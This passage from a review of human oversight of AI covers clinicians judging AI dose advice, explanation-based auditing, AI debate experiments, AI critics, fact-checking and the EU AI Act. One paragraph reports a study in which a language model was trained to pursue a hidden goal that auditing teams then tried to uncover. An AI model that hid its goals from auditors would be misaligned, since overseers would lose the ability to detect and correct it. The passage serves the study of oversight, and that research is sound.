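The 54-point gap in the first row is far larger than most gaps in discrimination in earlier experiments. The gap is larger still in the abstract, where 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice and 29% rejected safe advice. But only the 92% includes physicians who just asked for a senior opinion. If the figure for safe advice included them too, it would be at least 36%.

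The physicians' success is little evidence that explanations help, since the explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice. The physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients, which may have made them more cautious.

The last row of the table shows that unsafe advice still changed what physicians prescribed, even though most of them would have stopped the AI. The shift toward the AI's dose, as a share of its distance from the physician's own, was not measurably smaller for unsafe advice than for safe advice. A hospital that recorded only whether physicians accepted or rejected the AI would miss this influence.

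Physicians who doubt the AI may also have to resist pressure from other people. In one unsafe scenario per physician, an experimenter playing the nurse argued up to three times for letting the AI go ahead. Two physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe advice. Junior physicians also asked for second opinions more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so having a colleague to ask may protect patients more than another explanation would.

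### Auditing a model

Explanations could be useful for auditing a model even if they rarely help with individual decisions. A doctor checking one prediction has a few minutes and one explanation, while an auditor can look at hundreds of cases. A pattern too weak to justify rejecting any single prediction can become obvious over that many cases. The auditor can also test a suspicion, for instance by removing a mark from the images and running the model again, and can fix the model or keep it out of use.

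An early experiment supports this. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes how Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed people a model with a known fault and asked whether they trusted it. The model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the model after seeing only its predictions, but only 3 did after also seeing explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the fault was easy to see, and the students knew about machine learning.

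Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heatmaps, and decided whether the model was ready to sell. They failed to identify faulty models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on whether the labels looked right. The common claim that people rely more on predictions than on explanations therefore roughly held for auditing too.

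In a 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on misleading cues. They tested heatmaps, explanations based on human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. These methods worked poorly when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make a model appear to rely on a misleading cue when it didn't. An auditor using these methods could therefore miss a real fault or investigate one that doesn't exist.

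Newer tools have had at least one success. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, didn't. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools, which are meant to identify what a network's internal activity represents. But they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

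### Judging two AIs that disagree

Overseers may also have to judge answers that they lack the knowledge to check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a method for this called "debate", in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be easier to expose than to defend.

The first results with people were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some also saw short quotations from the story, and others saw the quotations with an argument for each answer. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments didn't improve it further. Humans wrote the arguments, so this isn't direct evidence about models.

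The arguments also didn't respond to each other, which might have been why they didn't help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments.

Later experiments were more favourable to debate. They compared it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific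 and technological developments.

| Experiment | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% |

Carro's result is weaker than it looks. Accuracy rose significantly after the debate, from 41% to 58%, but people who start below chance can improve just by guessing again. With about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be random variation (p ≈ 0.25 by a rough calculation). Adding a second group who read debates gives a better estimate, 61%, which is clearly above guessing. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of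 the total. An organisation could send the less confident judgments to someone else.

The comparison with a single adviser depends heavily on that adviser being wrong half the time. In Rahman's experiment, the published figures imply that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for the false answer. If an adviser were right with probability p and people reacted in the same way, their accuracy would be:

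0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches debate's 70% when p is about 0.7, so a single adviser that is right more often than that would do better than debate on this measure. The threshold is only a rough guide, because people might treat a more reliable adviser differently. But many of the models in earlier sections were more than 70% accurate.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic adviser. The researchers asked 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question a language model that had got three of the four right when asked directly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

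Participants were 71% accurate, while the model alone would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments didn't measurably raise overall accuracy, although it helped when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Each participant got one question that the model had originally answered wrongly. They answered it correctly in 72 of 192 cases, which is worse than a coin toss. In 20 of those 72, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. People succeeded in only 40 of the 72 by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

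### Critics and evidence

An AI critic that points out possible faults gives the overseer something specific to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise computer code. These critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a clear benefit of having a person involved.

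*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used models as judges to study when criticism helps. It helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges mostly summarised the criticism and checked the answer less often than they had without a critic. People may behave differently, but the experiments on verifiability also suggest that criticism should help most when the overseer can check it.

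In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of help for people checking facts in text written by Google's Gemini model. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. They kept its verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. The AI was only 60.5% accurate on those 280 sentences.

Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't measurably change their accuracy where the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people reasoning for both verdicts, like a one-round debate, neither helped nor harmed.

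Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw the evidence. Both figures beat the AI alone, so this is complementary performance. Some of the two-point difference may come from practice, because the unaided group worked earlier and people in this pool improved over time. In a later round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

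*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing requests to rule against defendants who haven't responded to a lawsuit. People using the tool were more accurate and faster than those without it. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. Reviewers in this task check a list of specific requirements, which may be why the review went better than when people are asked for an overall verdict.

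### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Three articles bear on explanations:

- Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and use the output properly. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and its known limits.
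- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

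According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Articles 13 and 14 don't require an explanation of every prediction. A provider could meet part of Article 13 by describing where a system tends to fail, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their behaviour descriptions. The duty on automation bias looks harder to fulfil. Jain and colleagues repeatedly warned their fact-checkers that the AI could be wrong or misleading, but the fact-checkers still relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict. The warnings clearly weren't enough to prevent this, though they may have reduced it somewhat, since the study had no group without warnings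 for comparison.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and objects to relying on them at all. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can blame the person overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt it.

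Oversight does sometimes work. The child-abuse hotline workers resisted wrong risk scores, and most of the intensive-care physicians would have stopped dangerous doses. In both cases, though, the overseers had professional training and information of their own, and many of the errors were large. These cases support Green's demand for evidence more than they support a general rule that a person must be present. A hospital could test its oversight by inserting known errors into a simulation and counting how many its staff catch, though Article 14 sets no minimum.

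### Reasons to explain that don't depend on accuracy

Explanations can be valuable even if they never help an overseer make a better decision. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and tells her that a missed payment counted against her. If she never missed one, she can challenge the decision with information that neither the model nor the bank's employee had. Article 86 supports this use of explanations. The experiments on AI-assisted decisions provide little evidence about it, because their participants were judging other people's cases.

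Explanations can also help establish who is responsible after something goes wrong, because an investigator needs to know what the model relied on and what the overseer saw at the time. Developers can use explanations to find faults before anyone uses the model, though Adebayo and colleagues found limits to this.

These uses make it more important that an explanation reflects what the model actually based its prediction on. A fact-checker can benefit from a quotation even if the model never used it, because the quotation is evidence about the claim. But a loan applicant who gets a false reason will spend her appeal disputing something that made no difference, or may find the reason so plausible that she doesn't appeal.
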